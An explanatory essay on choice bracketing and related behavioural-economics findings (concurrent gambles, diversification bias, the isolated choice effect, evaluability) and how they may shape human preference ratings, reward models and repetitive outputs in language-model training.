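# Choice bracketing in preference data: do raters judge single responses differently from sets?

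## What is choice bracketing, and where does it enter the training of language models?

Choice bracketing is the way people group their decisions when they have several to make. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes broad bracketing, where people weigh the consequences of all their choices together, from narrow bracketing, where they make each choice as if it were the only one. The idea comes from behavioural economics, where it explains some odd decisions about money. It bears on large language models because companies train them partly on human judgments of their responses, and people make almost all of those judgments one response or one pair of responses at a time.

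Suppose a prompt asks for a joke about coffee, and a rater (a person who judges model responses to produce training or test data) approves the response as good enough. If the same joke comes back under the same prompt once a week, the rater approves it each time, since it is as good as it was before. After five rounds, it has five approvals. But if the rater saw all five copies side by side, they might object that the set contains only one joke. It is an empirical question whether raters really do judge single responses differently from sets, and how much the difference matters to a model that learns only from judgments of single responses.

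The repetition is easy to find. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten responses from one model to the prompt "Tell me a funny joke". Three are the same joke about why scientists don't trust atoms, and four are the same one about a chicken at a séance. Any one of the ten would be acceptable on its own. However, that model had learned by imitating example answers, so raters' preferences cannot be the only cause of the repetition.

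### The concurrent gambles

The best-known demonstration of narrow bracketing is a pair of gambles that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, put to university students. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated it in London with small sums of real money. Their participants read both of these decisions before making either, and knew that both would count towards their pay:

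- Choose between A, a sure gain of £2.40, and B, a 25% chance of gaining £10 and a 75% chance of gaining nothing.
- Choose between C, a sure loss of £7.50, and D, a 75% chance of losing £10 and a 25% chance of losing nothing.

B is worth £2.50 on average, only ten pence more than A, which is certain. C and D both lose £7.50 on average, but D offers some chance of losing nothing. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to accept it when they stand to lose, so A and D is a natural pair to pick for someone who considers each decision separately.

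| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

B and C has the same odds as A and D, but pays ten pence more in both the good outcome and the bad one. It won't beat A and D on every play, because the good outcome depends on a different draw in each row, but it offers the better spread of results. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take B and C, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists call A and D a dominated choice.

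Of the 150 students who answered Tversky and Kahneman's version, with imaginary stakes of up to $1,000, 73% chose A and D and 3% chose B and C. When a separate group saw the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose B and C. In London, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that 28% of 53 participants chose A and D for small real stakes, while 40% chose B and D, the most common pair. The share choosing the dominated pair, A and D, rose to 54% when the sums were a hundred times larger and imaginary, and to 66% in a survey of the American public. No one in the laboratory chose it when the four combinations were written out in full. In another of the survey's problems, 29% still picked the dominated combination after seeing the totals, which Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain.

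The result does not depend on the particular payoffs used. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that a narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, independent gambles unless that person's aversion to a given risk stays exactly the same when every payoff shifts up or down by a fixed amount, which is true of few people. For the study of raters, the more useful finding is that many participants made the two decisions separately even though both were on one sheet of paper and the instructions told them to examine both.

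Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that people make about 89% of such decisions narrowly, though this relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same underlying tastes. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) tested for narrow bracketing directly, in tasks where people built investment portfolios, divided money between others or shopped. Between 40% and 43% of subjects chose consistently with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% with broad bracketing. After adjusting for how precisely each theory predicts behaviour, they found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects. These experiments give good reason to expect narrow bracketing from raters, but they didn't measure it, since none of the subjects were rating text.

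### When the bracket matters

Narrow and broad bracketers make identical choices if the value of two bundles together always equals the sum of their separate values, U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y). *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* contains a proof of this.

Much of the dispute about repeated jokes is over whether that condition holds. If five strangers each ask for one joke and all receive the same one, the values may well add, because nobody sees the repeat. But if one person asks five times, the second copy is worth almost nothing to them, and five separate approvals greatly overstate the value of what they received. Read and colleagues held that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions, so judging one response at a time is not in itself a mistake.

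*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) also distinguishes narrow bracketing from "correlation neglect", in which a person tries to optimise the total but misjudges how the parts depend on each other. A rater who remembers earlier copies of the coffee joke but approves another because the form covers only this response is bracketing narrowly. A rater who has forgotten the earlier copies lacks information, and a reminder would help only that rater. Tversky and Kahneman's students were free to combine their two decisions, but copies of a joke may go to different raters on different days, and the usual rating form has no box for objecting to the collection. In that case the task imposes narrow bracketing, regardless of the rater's own habits.

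### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard way to train language models on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes all the steps for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Laboratories have changed many details since, but the order of the steps is still the easiest way to see where the format of a judgment enters training.

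The process starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. Raters then received four to nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. They scored each response by itself from 1 to 7 for overall quality, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and finally ranked all the responses to that prompt from best to worst.

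Ouyang and colleagues trained on the rankings by splitting each one into all its possible pairs and discarding ties, so four responses produced up to six comparisons and nine produced up to 36. Other developers start from pairs, and many now replace the human rater with a model, called an AI judge. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone ends up with pairs in which one response is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

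These pairs are the preference data from which developers train a reward model, a second model whose output is a single number for a given prompt and response. The link between the pairs and the number is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption that dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores, r(a) and r(b):

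P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. Because only differences count, adding ten points to every response for a prompt would not change the probabilities. A high score therefore has no absolute meaning, and neither does the label "chosen". Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is often just better than whatever the rater saw next to it, and that every response on the screen may have been wrong.

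The reward model's input is the prompt and one response. It doesn't include anything else the language model has written for that prompt, so five copies of the coffee joke all get the same score. This follows from the design alone, so it would be true even if every rater strongly preferred variety.

In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever quirks the reward model happens to overvalue. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which in their case was the model that had learned from the example answers. In its basic form the training maximises

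average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the distribution of responses from the model in training and π_ref the distribution from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The weight β sets the price of moving away, and for InstructGPT it was 0.02.

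The reward term in this expression is an average over responses scored one at a time. A model that tells the same joke on every request therefore scores the same on that term as a model that tells a hundred different, equally good jokes. Only the KL term depends on how the model spreads its responses. It penalises departure from the reference model, so it encourages variety only to the extent that the reference model is varied. The distribution that best balances the two terms has an exact formula, from which we can calculate how strongly the objective favours repetition.

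Mode collapse is extreme repetition, in which a model keeps giving a few similar responses even though many good ones exist. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes it as favouring a narrow set of responses over all the plausible ones. A model that tells every user the same coffee joke has collapsed, because it could tell many other good jokes. Always naming Paris as the capital of France doesn't count as collapse, since that question has only one correct answer.

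*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) counts a model as having lost diversity if its outputs are more uniform than those of its base model. The study followed the Olmo 3 family of open models through each stage of training, covering 13 models and 15 tasks. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, more of the loss occurred while they were learning to imitate example answers, whereas in ordinary instruction-following models more occurred during training on preference pairs. Training on preference data can therefore reduce diversity, and by how much depends on the data used in earlier stages.

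### Three features of a rating task

"Raters judge responses one at a time" can mean several things, and readers can easily mistake experiments on one meaning for evidence about another.

Choice bracketing may refer to how many responses the rater can see. In separate evaluation the rater judges a response on its own, and in joint evaluation the rater sees at least one alternative. This affects what the rater can notice, because a missing detail may not be apparent until a second response supplies it.

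It may instead refer to how many decisions the rater makes together, which is bracketing in the strict sense. A rater with a hundred comparisons to make usually settles each one and moves on. Broad bracketing would mean considering the combined effect of all hundred verdicts. Experiments vary this by having people choose several snacks or hire several employees, either all at once or one by one.

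Finally, a rater can give one verdict on a whole group of responses, which is called a set judgment or portfolio judgment. Only this format lets the rater record that five individually good jokes make a bad set.

The confusion does the most harm in ranking, because ranking looks like a judgment of a set. A rater who ranks nine responses sees and places all nine in one sitting, but the result only orders the individual responses by quality. If five of the nine are the same joke, the rater can tie them, and the InstructGPT procedure dropped those ties from the training data. The ranking doesn't show whether the nine together would serve a user well, or whether the rater would swap the second-best response for a weaker but different one.

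| Format | Responses in view | Decisions made together | What the verdict concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | One | One | One response |
| Pairwise choice | Two | One | One response relative to another |
| Ranking | Several | Several placements in a single ordering | Each response relative to the others |
| Set judgment | Several | One verdict on the whole, or several selections if the rater picks the members | The set |

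The entries describe what the rater does, which may not be clear from the stored data. Lambert explains that the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, were built from scores on individual completions, by matching the highest-rated completion for a prompt with a randomly selected lower-rated one. The resulting pairs look as if raters had compared the completions side by side. Data from image generators can be misleading in the opposite way. Midjourney shows its users several pictures at once and learns from the one they select, so the company records a verdict on one picture even though the user was looking at a set.

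## Do people choose more variety when they choose several things at once?

People who choose several snacks at once take more variety than people who choose the same number one at a time. Simonson (1990) showed this in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* with students who would each get a snack at three class meetings over three weeks. Of the students who chose all three snacks at the first meeting, 64% took three different ones, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day they would get it. Simonson and Winer (1992) found a similar pattern in families' yogurt purchases. The more yogurt a family bought at once, the more varied the flavours, and large purchases often included unusual flavours that the family never bought separately.

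The result could mean that people who plan ahead see their own interests clearly, and that people who choose week by week fail to carry out a plan they would have liked. It could also mean that the planners are wrong about what they will want. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, tested these explanations in four experiments and concluded that the planners were wrong. Diversification bias is choosing more variety in a combined choice than one wants when the time comes to consume the items. The experiments matter for the study of raters mainly because of what they show about the causes of this bias. Only some of the possible causes could affect a rater, because a rater never eats the snack.

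### Good reasons for variety

In the first experiment, Read and Loewenstein gave snacks to 378 students in 16 undergraduate classes that met weekly. Each student chose three times from six snacks, including Snickers bars, Oreos and tortilla chips. The variety score was the number of different kinds a student took, from 1 to 3. The experiment had seven conditions.

| Condition | Mean variety | Took three different snacks |
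|---|---|---|
| Separate choices, one a week | 1.61 | 3 of 41 |
| Separate choices, with advance notice and a record of earlier picks | 1.66 | 8 of 50 |
| Separate choices, after predicting them in the first week | 1.94 | 15 of 48 |
| Combined choice | 2.27 | 25 of 56 |
| Combined choice, after a taste of every snack | 2.29 | 22 of 48 |
| Combined choice, with a taste of every snack to follow | 2.14 | 15 of 44 |
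| Combined choice, after imagining eating all three at once | 2.35 | 27 of 52 |

People who chose their snacks separately picked an average of 1.61 different snacks, compared with 2.27 for those who made a combined choice. Simonson's finding held up, although this time 45% of combined choosers took three different snacks. The other conditions tested sensible reasons people might have for choosing more variety in a combined choice.

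One such reason is caution. Someone who isn't sure which snacks they like can take several kinds to avoid getting a bad one three times. If caution were the reason, students who had just tasted all six snacks should have wanted less variety, but they chose as much as everyone else. Another possible reason is curiosity, since trying different snacks helps a person choose better in future. Tasting all six provides that information whether it happens before or after the choice, so curiosity should have led to less variety in both tasting conditions. Only the students who expected a taste afterwards chose slightly less, and the four combined conditions did not differ significantly.

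A third explanation is that separate choosers may have wanted variety but lost track of what they had already eaten. Read and Loewenstein told one group at the start that they would choose three times, and had them record every choice on the same form. Variety barely changed, from 1.61 to 1.66. They also tested whether combined choosers pick different snacks to save effort, but people took less time to choose when all the items had to be identical.

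Students had some idea of how much variety they would choose. Those who predicted their later picks expected a mean variety of 1.90, less than students who chose everything at once and more than students who chose separately without predicting first. They then chose almost exactly what they had predicted, so they may have treated their predictions as plans.

The experiment's main weakness is that Read and Loewenstein assigned whole classes to conditions, two or three per condition, but analysed the students as if they had assigned each one individually. A class with unusual tastes could have shifted a condition's mean. Still, all four combined conditions scored well above both ordinary separate ones, and several classes would have to be unusual to produce that by chance.

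### Time contraction

Because the good reasons for choosing variety looked doubtful, Read and Loewenstein proposed two mechanisms that involve error. In the first, which they called time contraction, people planning several occasions in advance treat the gaps between them as shorter than they are, so they expect to tire of a favourite that they would still enjoy.

A little algebra makes the idea precise. In their model, the value of a bundle of two goods rises with

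a₁q₁^r + a₂q₂^r

where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities of each good, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the person likes them, and r lies between 0 and 1. When r is 1, a third Snickers bar is as good as the first. The lower r is, the faster the person tires of repetition. Because people recover between snacks, r rises towards 1 as the gap between them grows.

Suppose a student rates Snickers at 1 and Oreos at 0.8. Three Snickers are then worth 3^r, and two Snickers with one packet of Oreos are worth 2^r + 0.8, where r is lower when the snacks are eaten closer together. If the snacks are a week apart, r is close to 1 and three Snickers are worth more than the mixture, at about 3 versus 2.8. If they are all eaten in one afternoon, r might be 0.5, and the mixture is worth more, at 2.21 versus 1.73. A student who mentally shortens the time between snacks chooses for the three weeks as if choosing for the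 afternoon. Read and Loewenstein represented this with a factor, λ, that shrinks the gap between snacks. At λ = 1 the student allows for the full week, and at λ = 0 the student plans as if eating everything at once.

The best evidence comes from the order in which students scheduled their snacks. Someone who takes two of one kind and one of another can arrange them in three ways, so a random order would put the odd one in the middle a third of the time. Separate choosers put it in the middle 28% of the time, and combined choosers 65%. The combined choosers were apparently giving themselves time to recover from their favourite, which the separate choosers turned out not to need. Kahneman and Snell (1992) found a similar error in people who ate a bowl of yogurt on seven consecutive days. They expected to like it much less by the end, but liked it slightly more than on the first day.

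Read and Loewenstein also predicted that people would choose less variety if their attention was drawn to the time between snacks. They asked 122 graduate students to imagine eating one snack a day for three days, and one a week for three weeks. Students who planned the weeks first chose about as much variety for them (a mean of 2.17) as the other group, who planned the days first, chose for the days (2.32). When this second group then planned the weeks, their mean fell to 1.90. In a test with real snacks and 61 undergraduates, mean variety for weekly snacks was 2.29 without the comparison to daily snacks and 2.00 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

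One test gave the opposite of the expected result. The students in the last row of the table first imagined eating all three snacks at once, which should have made the week-long gaps stand out, but they chose the most variety of any group. Read and Loewenstein suggested that these students had started from their imaginary choice, which averaged 2.6, and had not adjusted far enough. That may be right, but they proposed it only after seeing the result.

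### Choosing a package

The second mechanism is choice bracketing. People who make several choices together tend to see them as a package, and the easiest way to fill a package is to take some of each option, whereas the easiest way to make a single choice is to take the favourite. Neither rule depends on predicting boredom, so to test bracketing separately, Read and Loewenstein needed a setting in which the time between choosing and eating was the same for everyone.

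In an experiment on Halloween 1993, children trick-or-treating at two neighbouring houses found large stacks of two similar chocolate bars, Three Musketeers and Milky Way. Some children chose any two bars at one house, while the others chose one bar at each house, less than a minute apart. All 13 children who chose both bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who chose separately, 12 ended up with two different bars, about as many as if they had chosen at random each time.

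This result is striking, but the study was very small, with only 38 children aged roughly 3 to 14. The researchers assigned them by the direction they were walking down the street, and reversed the directions after about an hour because too few were arriving from one side. Friends who walked together may also have copied one another, which would make the 13 matching choices weaker evidence than they seem. Still, the study shows a large difference where time contraction should have played no part.

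The layout of a form can have a similar effect. Read, Loewenstein and Camerer also asked people to imagine a week-long conference and tick the days on which they would order a rich bread pudding. One form listed the whole week together, and the other divided it into weekdays and weekend. People ordered an average of 2.3 puddings on the first form and 4 on the second, apparently because they allowed themselves a certain number per period.

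### Did people want the variety they chose?

When the students who had chosen all their snacks at once came to collect the second and third, Read and Loewenstein asked whether they would now prefer something else. Among the 84 students with complete answers, mean variety fell from 2.09 in the original choices to 1.80 in the restated ones. Thirty-seven had changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those wanted less variety than they had planned. With six snacks on offer, random changes of mind would mostly have increased variety, so they probably don't explain the drop. But more than half of the students still wanted exactly what they had planned.

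Read, Antonides and colleagues tested the same question with audio tracks in *Which Is Better* (2001). People liked low-variety sets most, but were more likely to choose high-variety sets when they picked both tracks together. If the same happens with model responses, the set a person prefers when assembling it may be worse for its users.

Not everyone accepts that this is a bias. Salisbury and Feinberg called the effect robust, according to the news report *New model explains why we overestimate our future choices* (2008), but proposed random noise as a cause. This is plausible in part, since someone who picked three snacks from the six kinds by rolling a die would average 2.53 kinds, more than the 2.27 of the ordinary combined choosers. If people are less sure of themselves when they choose for the future, their choices could be more varied than on the day, even without any wish for variety.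 But noise wouldn't place the odd snack in the middle two times out of three, and it would be very unlikely to give all 13 children one bar of each kind.

In *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, Fox and Semple (2024) examined records of yogurt purchases and concluded that what people bought, and how they ate it, fitted a sensible response to not knowing what they would want later, rather than diversification bias. A mixed stock of yogurt is useful to a family that can decide each morning which one to open, but Simonson's students had to assign each snack to a particular day. Fox and Semple's findings therefore make it harder to call ordinary shoppers biased, but they don't explain the snack experiments.

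Read and Loewenstein's first experiment successfully replicated Simonson's. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated seven of the studies of choice bracketing that Read and colleagues had reviewed in 1999, using a sample of 896 Americans. Their paper was a Registered Report, a format in which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results.

In a related effect called partition dependence, people tend to spread their choices across whatever groups someone has sorted the options into. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tested one earlier experimental design three times and found that visual groupings did not reliably change what people chose. They don't dispute the general effect, but a designer who hopes to change raters' behaviour by rearranging the screen should test that arrangement first.

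### Hiring one person or several

Hiring is closer to rating than choosing snacks is, because the person choosing doesn't consume what they choose. In *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020) ran six preregistered experiments with 3,509 participants. They found an isolated choice effect, in which people who make one selection are less likely than people who make several together to pick a candidate who would add to a group's diversity.

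In the first experiment, participants imagined hiring for a technology company with five posts to fill. For each post, they saw three candidates' photographs, most recent jobs and years of experience. When one of the candidates was a woman, she had more experience than one of the men and less than the other. Some participants filled one post, and others filled all five on the same screen. Participants chose women 7.4% of the time when filling one post and 18.0% of the time when filling all five.

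Every participant compared three candidates for every post, so everyone was in joint evaluation. Because only the number of decisions differed, a better view of the alternatives cannot explain the result.

| Task | Participants | Women chosen, isolated | Women chosen, collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring for a technology company | 500 | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Recommending authors for a school English course | 598 | 24.0% | 29.5% |
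| Hiring, then answering a question about diversity | 502 | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Hiring, with no mention of diversity | 1,038 (with the next row) | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Hiring, after reading that the company values diversity | | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| Hiring a team leader for a real business competition | 271 | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Recommending speakers for a real conference | 600 | 32.2% | 45.8% |

The size of the effect varies considerably. It was smallest when people chose authors, where it only just reached statistical significance, and in the third experiment it narrowly missed significance. In the author experiment, a person who names five authors includes their fifth favourite, while a person who names one would normally give their favourite, and favourites might more often be men. To deal with this objection, Chang and colleagues asked each person naming a single author for the one at a random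 place in their personal top five, so that both groups supplied equal numbers of first to fifth choices.

Supplementary studies tested other explanations. Giving the isolated choosers four unrelated decisions, such as picking a couch, did not remove the effect, so tiredness from making more decisions is not the cause. With the sexes of all the candidates swapped, so that men were in the minority, isolated choosers picked fewer men. The participants were therefore adding whichever sex was scarce, not simply favouring women.

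Chang and colleagues propose that people pay more attention to diversity when they choose several candidates together, because diversity is a property of a group, not of a single candidate. Someone filling five posts can notice that all five choices are men, but someone filling one post has no group to look at. In the third experiment, collective choosers reported considering diversity more than isolated choosers did, averaging 4.03 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale. Statistically, this accounted for the difference in whom they hired. But participants reported this after choosing, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than why they did it.

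The fourth experiment is better evidence, because Chang and colleagues controlled attention directly. In one sentence, they told half of the participants that the company strongly valued diversity. This raised the share of women to about 37% in both conditions and eliminated the gap between isolated and collective choice. In another supplementary study, the gap was no longer significant when participants learned that women made up only 19% of the organisation, though it persisted when the figure was 48%. People who chose in isolation were evidently willing to act on diversity when reminded of it.

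Luo, Zhou and Song (2022), in *The isolated choice effect*, extended the work to race, with eight experiments and 2,792 participants. In pools with more white people than black people, isolated choosers were less likely to select black people than collective choosers were. Some of the decisions were about whom to dismiss, where choosing collectively puts black people at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues argue that the effect may help to explain why black employees are underrepresented, because companies often hire people one at a time but lay them off in groups. On that account, people diversify whatever list they are drawing up, even when it would be fairer not to.

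These experiments are more relevant to rating than the snack studies because they combined choices from different people. Read and Loewenstein's separate choosers each chose three times, while Chang and colleagues' isolated choosers each made one relevant choice, and the researchers pooled those choices to see what sort of group they would produce. Preference data is combined in much the same way when a company sends copies of a prompt to different raters. Chang and colleagues did not test one person hiring repeatedly over several months, and they say that such a field study would be valuable.

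### How common is narrow bracketing?

People behave differently when they choose several things together, but Ellis and Freeman give good reason to doubt that people work out which combination is best. Narrow bracketing best fitted 74% of their subjects, broad bracketing 13%, and an intermediate model 6%.

In one of their investment tasks, subjects had 10 tokens to divide between asset A, which paid $1 a token if a die showed 1 to 3, and asset B, which paid $1.20 a token if it showed 4 to 6. On a second page they had 16 tokens to divide between assets C and D, which paid $1 a token on the same two outcomes. A broad bracketer who dislikes risk should put all 10 tokens in B, then 14 in C and two in D, for a certain $14. The most common response was four in A and six in B, then eight each in C and D. Each split looks cautious on its own, but together they pay $12 or $15.20, depending on the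 die, which is riskier than the certain $14 and lower on average.

The narrow bracketers in this task spread their tokens more evenly within each part than the broad bracketers did, so narrow bracketing does not always produce sameness. Narrow bracketers choose whatever looks best in each part by itself, which is usually the favourite for snacks and usually a mixture for investments.

The rate of broad bracketing depended on the task. Ellis and Freeman classified 2% of subjects as broad bracketers when they invested, 10% when they divided money between two strangers, and 27% when they shopped for imaginary apples and oranges. The shopping task had a known payoff that rewarded a balanced basket, so Ellis and Freeman could calculate how much the error cost. In one two-part decision, narrow bracketers lost an average of $1.41 compared with the best possible basket, and broad bracketers lost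 $0.29.

Ellis and Freeman also tried to make people bracket more broadly. In an online version of the investment task with 200 participants, some saw both parts side by side instead of on separate tabs, and some read an instruction to examine both parts before choosing. Neither change had a significant effect, and only two of the 200 qualified as broad bracketers. Among those who had the tabs, 28 opened both before settling their choices in every two-part decision, and 21 of them were still narrow bracketers. Ellis and Freeman warn against reading too much into these results because broad bracketing was rare in every version, and they suspect stronger aids might work better.

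In the hiring experiments, by contrast, filling several posts on one screen was enough to change people's choices. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the hiring task is easier. A person can see at a glance that a list of five men lacks variety, and can correct it by changing one name. Working out that an all-B investment on one page balances a nearly all-C investment on the next takes deliberate calculation. If that is right, raters who choose several responses together may well notice duplicates, but we shouldn't expect them to find the best set.

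### Which mechanisms could apply to a rater?

None of these experiments involved rating text, so applying their results to raters is an inference, and that inference is stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

Time contraction applies least directly to raters. A rater won't hear the coffee joke five times, so they have no future boredom of their own to misjudge, though they might misjudge someone else's. Read and Loewenstein describe a party host who bought several brands of premium beer. The guests quickly finished one brand, the host's own favourite, and left a large stock of the others. This is only an anecdote, but a rater who assembles five jokes could make the same mistake by imagining one user reading them in a row, when the jokes will really arrive weeks apart or go to five different people.

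Caution applies differently here because the rater doesn't know which kind of joke a user likes. A mixed set is more likely to contain one that works, which is a good reason for variety if the user will see the whole set, but not if the user will see only one joke drawn from it.

The rule of taking some of each should apply whenever raters pick several responses together. Most rating tasks differ because raters see nothing on the screen to suggest that the winning responses belong together.

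The remaining explanation, attention, is the most plausible because it doesn't depend on consumption. Chang and colleagues point out that forecasts of boredom and uncertain tastes can't easily explain hiring decisions, since nobody can hire the same person twice and candidates aren't used up. Repetition, like diversity, is a property of a group, so a rater can't see it with only one joke on the screen. But participants in the hiring studies may have thought diversity was good for the team or morally required, or may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. A rater has no comparable reason to feel uneasy about approving the same joke twice, so we can't infer much about the size of the effect in rating from its size in hiring.

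The two lines of research also produced different results for the simplest remedy, which is to show raters what they or others have already approved. The gap between isolated and collective choices was no longer significant when Chang and colleagues told participants how few women an organisation employed. But Read and Loewenstein's students kept choosing the same snacks even with their earlier choices listed in front of them. They could see the repetition and didn't mind it, so a reminder will probably help only raters who already think repetition is a fault.

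## Do raters reach different verdicts when they score one response and when they compare two?

In the hiring experiments, everyone compared the same three candidates, and only the number of decisions changed. A rater who scores one response and a rater who compares two each make a single decision, but they differ in how many responses they see, and that difference alone can reverse a preference.

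Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed this with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a dictionary. Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the larger.

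Hsee's explanation is that few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 20,000 means little to them until they see it next to 10,000. But anyone can tell without a comparison that a torn cover is a fault. Hsee calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a value is without a comparison. Under the evaluability hypothesis, hard attributes count for more in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, and easy attributes count for less. Any reversal should therefore favor the option that is better on the hard attribute when people see both.

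The difference between $24 and $20 could by itself be due to chance, though the reversal as a whole almost certainly wasn't. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Hsee eliminated the reversal. He had 202 students price two CD players. One held five discs and the other held 20, but the five-disc player had less distortion. Some students were told that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, so they could tell how good each figure was. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

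| What the students saw | Low distortion, 5 discs | High distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the range | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw one player without the range based their price on the number of discs, which they understood. The prices from students who saw one player with the range ranked the players in the same order as the prices from people who saw both. The range gave them the information they would otherwise have got from seeing a second player.

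In another of their experiments, which is closer to rating, 294 students scored a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam result. Students who knew nothing else about the exam gave an average of 5.13 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.84 to one with 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible result and 1,400 the best gave averages of 3.04 and 8.30. A rater who doesn't know how good the other responses to a prompt are may likewise give middling scores to responses of quite different quality.

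Raters who score one response at a time usually have some sense of the range of quality, either from the responses they have already scored or from training examples. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, because a person who judges options one at a time may remember the earlier ones. But the range for one prompt may not carry over to the next. Without a second response for comparison, it is much harder to judge whether an explanation is as clear as it could have been than to judge a spelling mistake.

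Hsee and colleagues also distinguish the evaluation mode (joint or separate) from the evaluation scale, the kind of answer a person gives, such as a price, a score or a choice. The dictionary experiment changed only the mode, since everyone named a price. Studies of model responses often change both, because they compare scores for single responses with choices between two responses.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

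In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the first large test on model responses. They took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and recruited 26 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Thirteen scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw the pairs and chose the better response or declared a tie. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their verdicts. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

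The paper's headline result is that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. The full results for the human workers are milder and don't show that raters usually change their minds when the format changes.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 wins | Comparison: response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
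| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agreed exactly on 40.6% of pairs. On another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so about three quarters of mismatches involved a tie. Strict reversals, in which the rating favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other, made up 14.2% of pairs.

Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, and in about a third of those the winners were opposite. That is a fairly high rate, since two unrelated formats would produce opposite winners about half the time. Exact agreement also looks weak compared with chance, which would produce about 33% given how often each format led to a tie or a win.

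The number of ties depends partly on the design of the forms. A seven-point scale can't record a small difference between two good responses, and roughly 80% of the responses scored above 4. Raters comparing two responses could choose "Equally Good/Bad" but were instructed to use it sparingly. Bansal and colleagues also rounded average ratings to whole numbers when they measured agreement between workers. If they did so here too, rounding created some of the ties. A tie on one form and a narrow win on the other therefore don't always contradict each other.

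Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their verdicts. In one reversal, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Both responses broke the rules. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the longer one, and one said it managed "to make a riddle out of it" while the other was "kind of boring in comparison". The workers who scored the responses separately checked them against the instructions. They gave the longer response a 2, pointing out that it was too long and had no blank, and gave the other a 4.

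This fits Hsee's account quite well. Raters can check a word limit by reading one response, but dullness is easier to notice next to a livelier response. But a few examples aren't enough to establish a general rule about what raters look for in each format. Bansal and colleagues suggest in their abstract that raters reward dense responses when scoring and accurate ones when comparing, while the workers in this example did roughly the opposite.

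The two formats also produced different winners more often when the two responses had similar ratings. The ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points when the formats produced different winners, compared with 1.58 points when they produced the same one. Workers who compared the responses disagreed more with one another about pairs on which the formats conflicted.

The main test changed both the number of responses workers saw and the scale they used, so either could have caused the mismatches. In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues describe a further test that kept the scale the same, in which workers saw two responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate scores for 58% of 500 pairs, about the same rate as before. This suggests that seeing a second response changed the verdicts, as Hsee would predict.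 But the 58% again counts ties as mismatches, and some mismatches would have appeared even if the workers had scored the same responses separately a second time.

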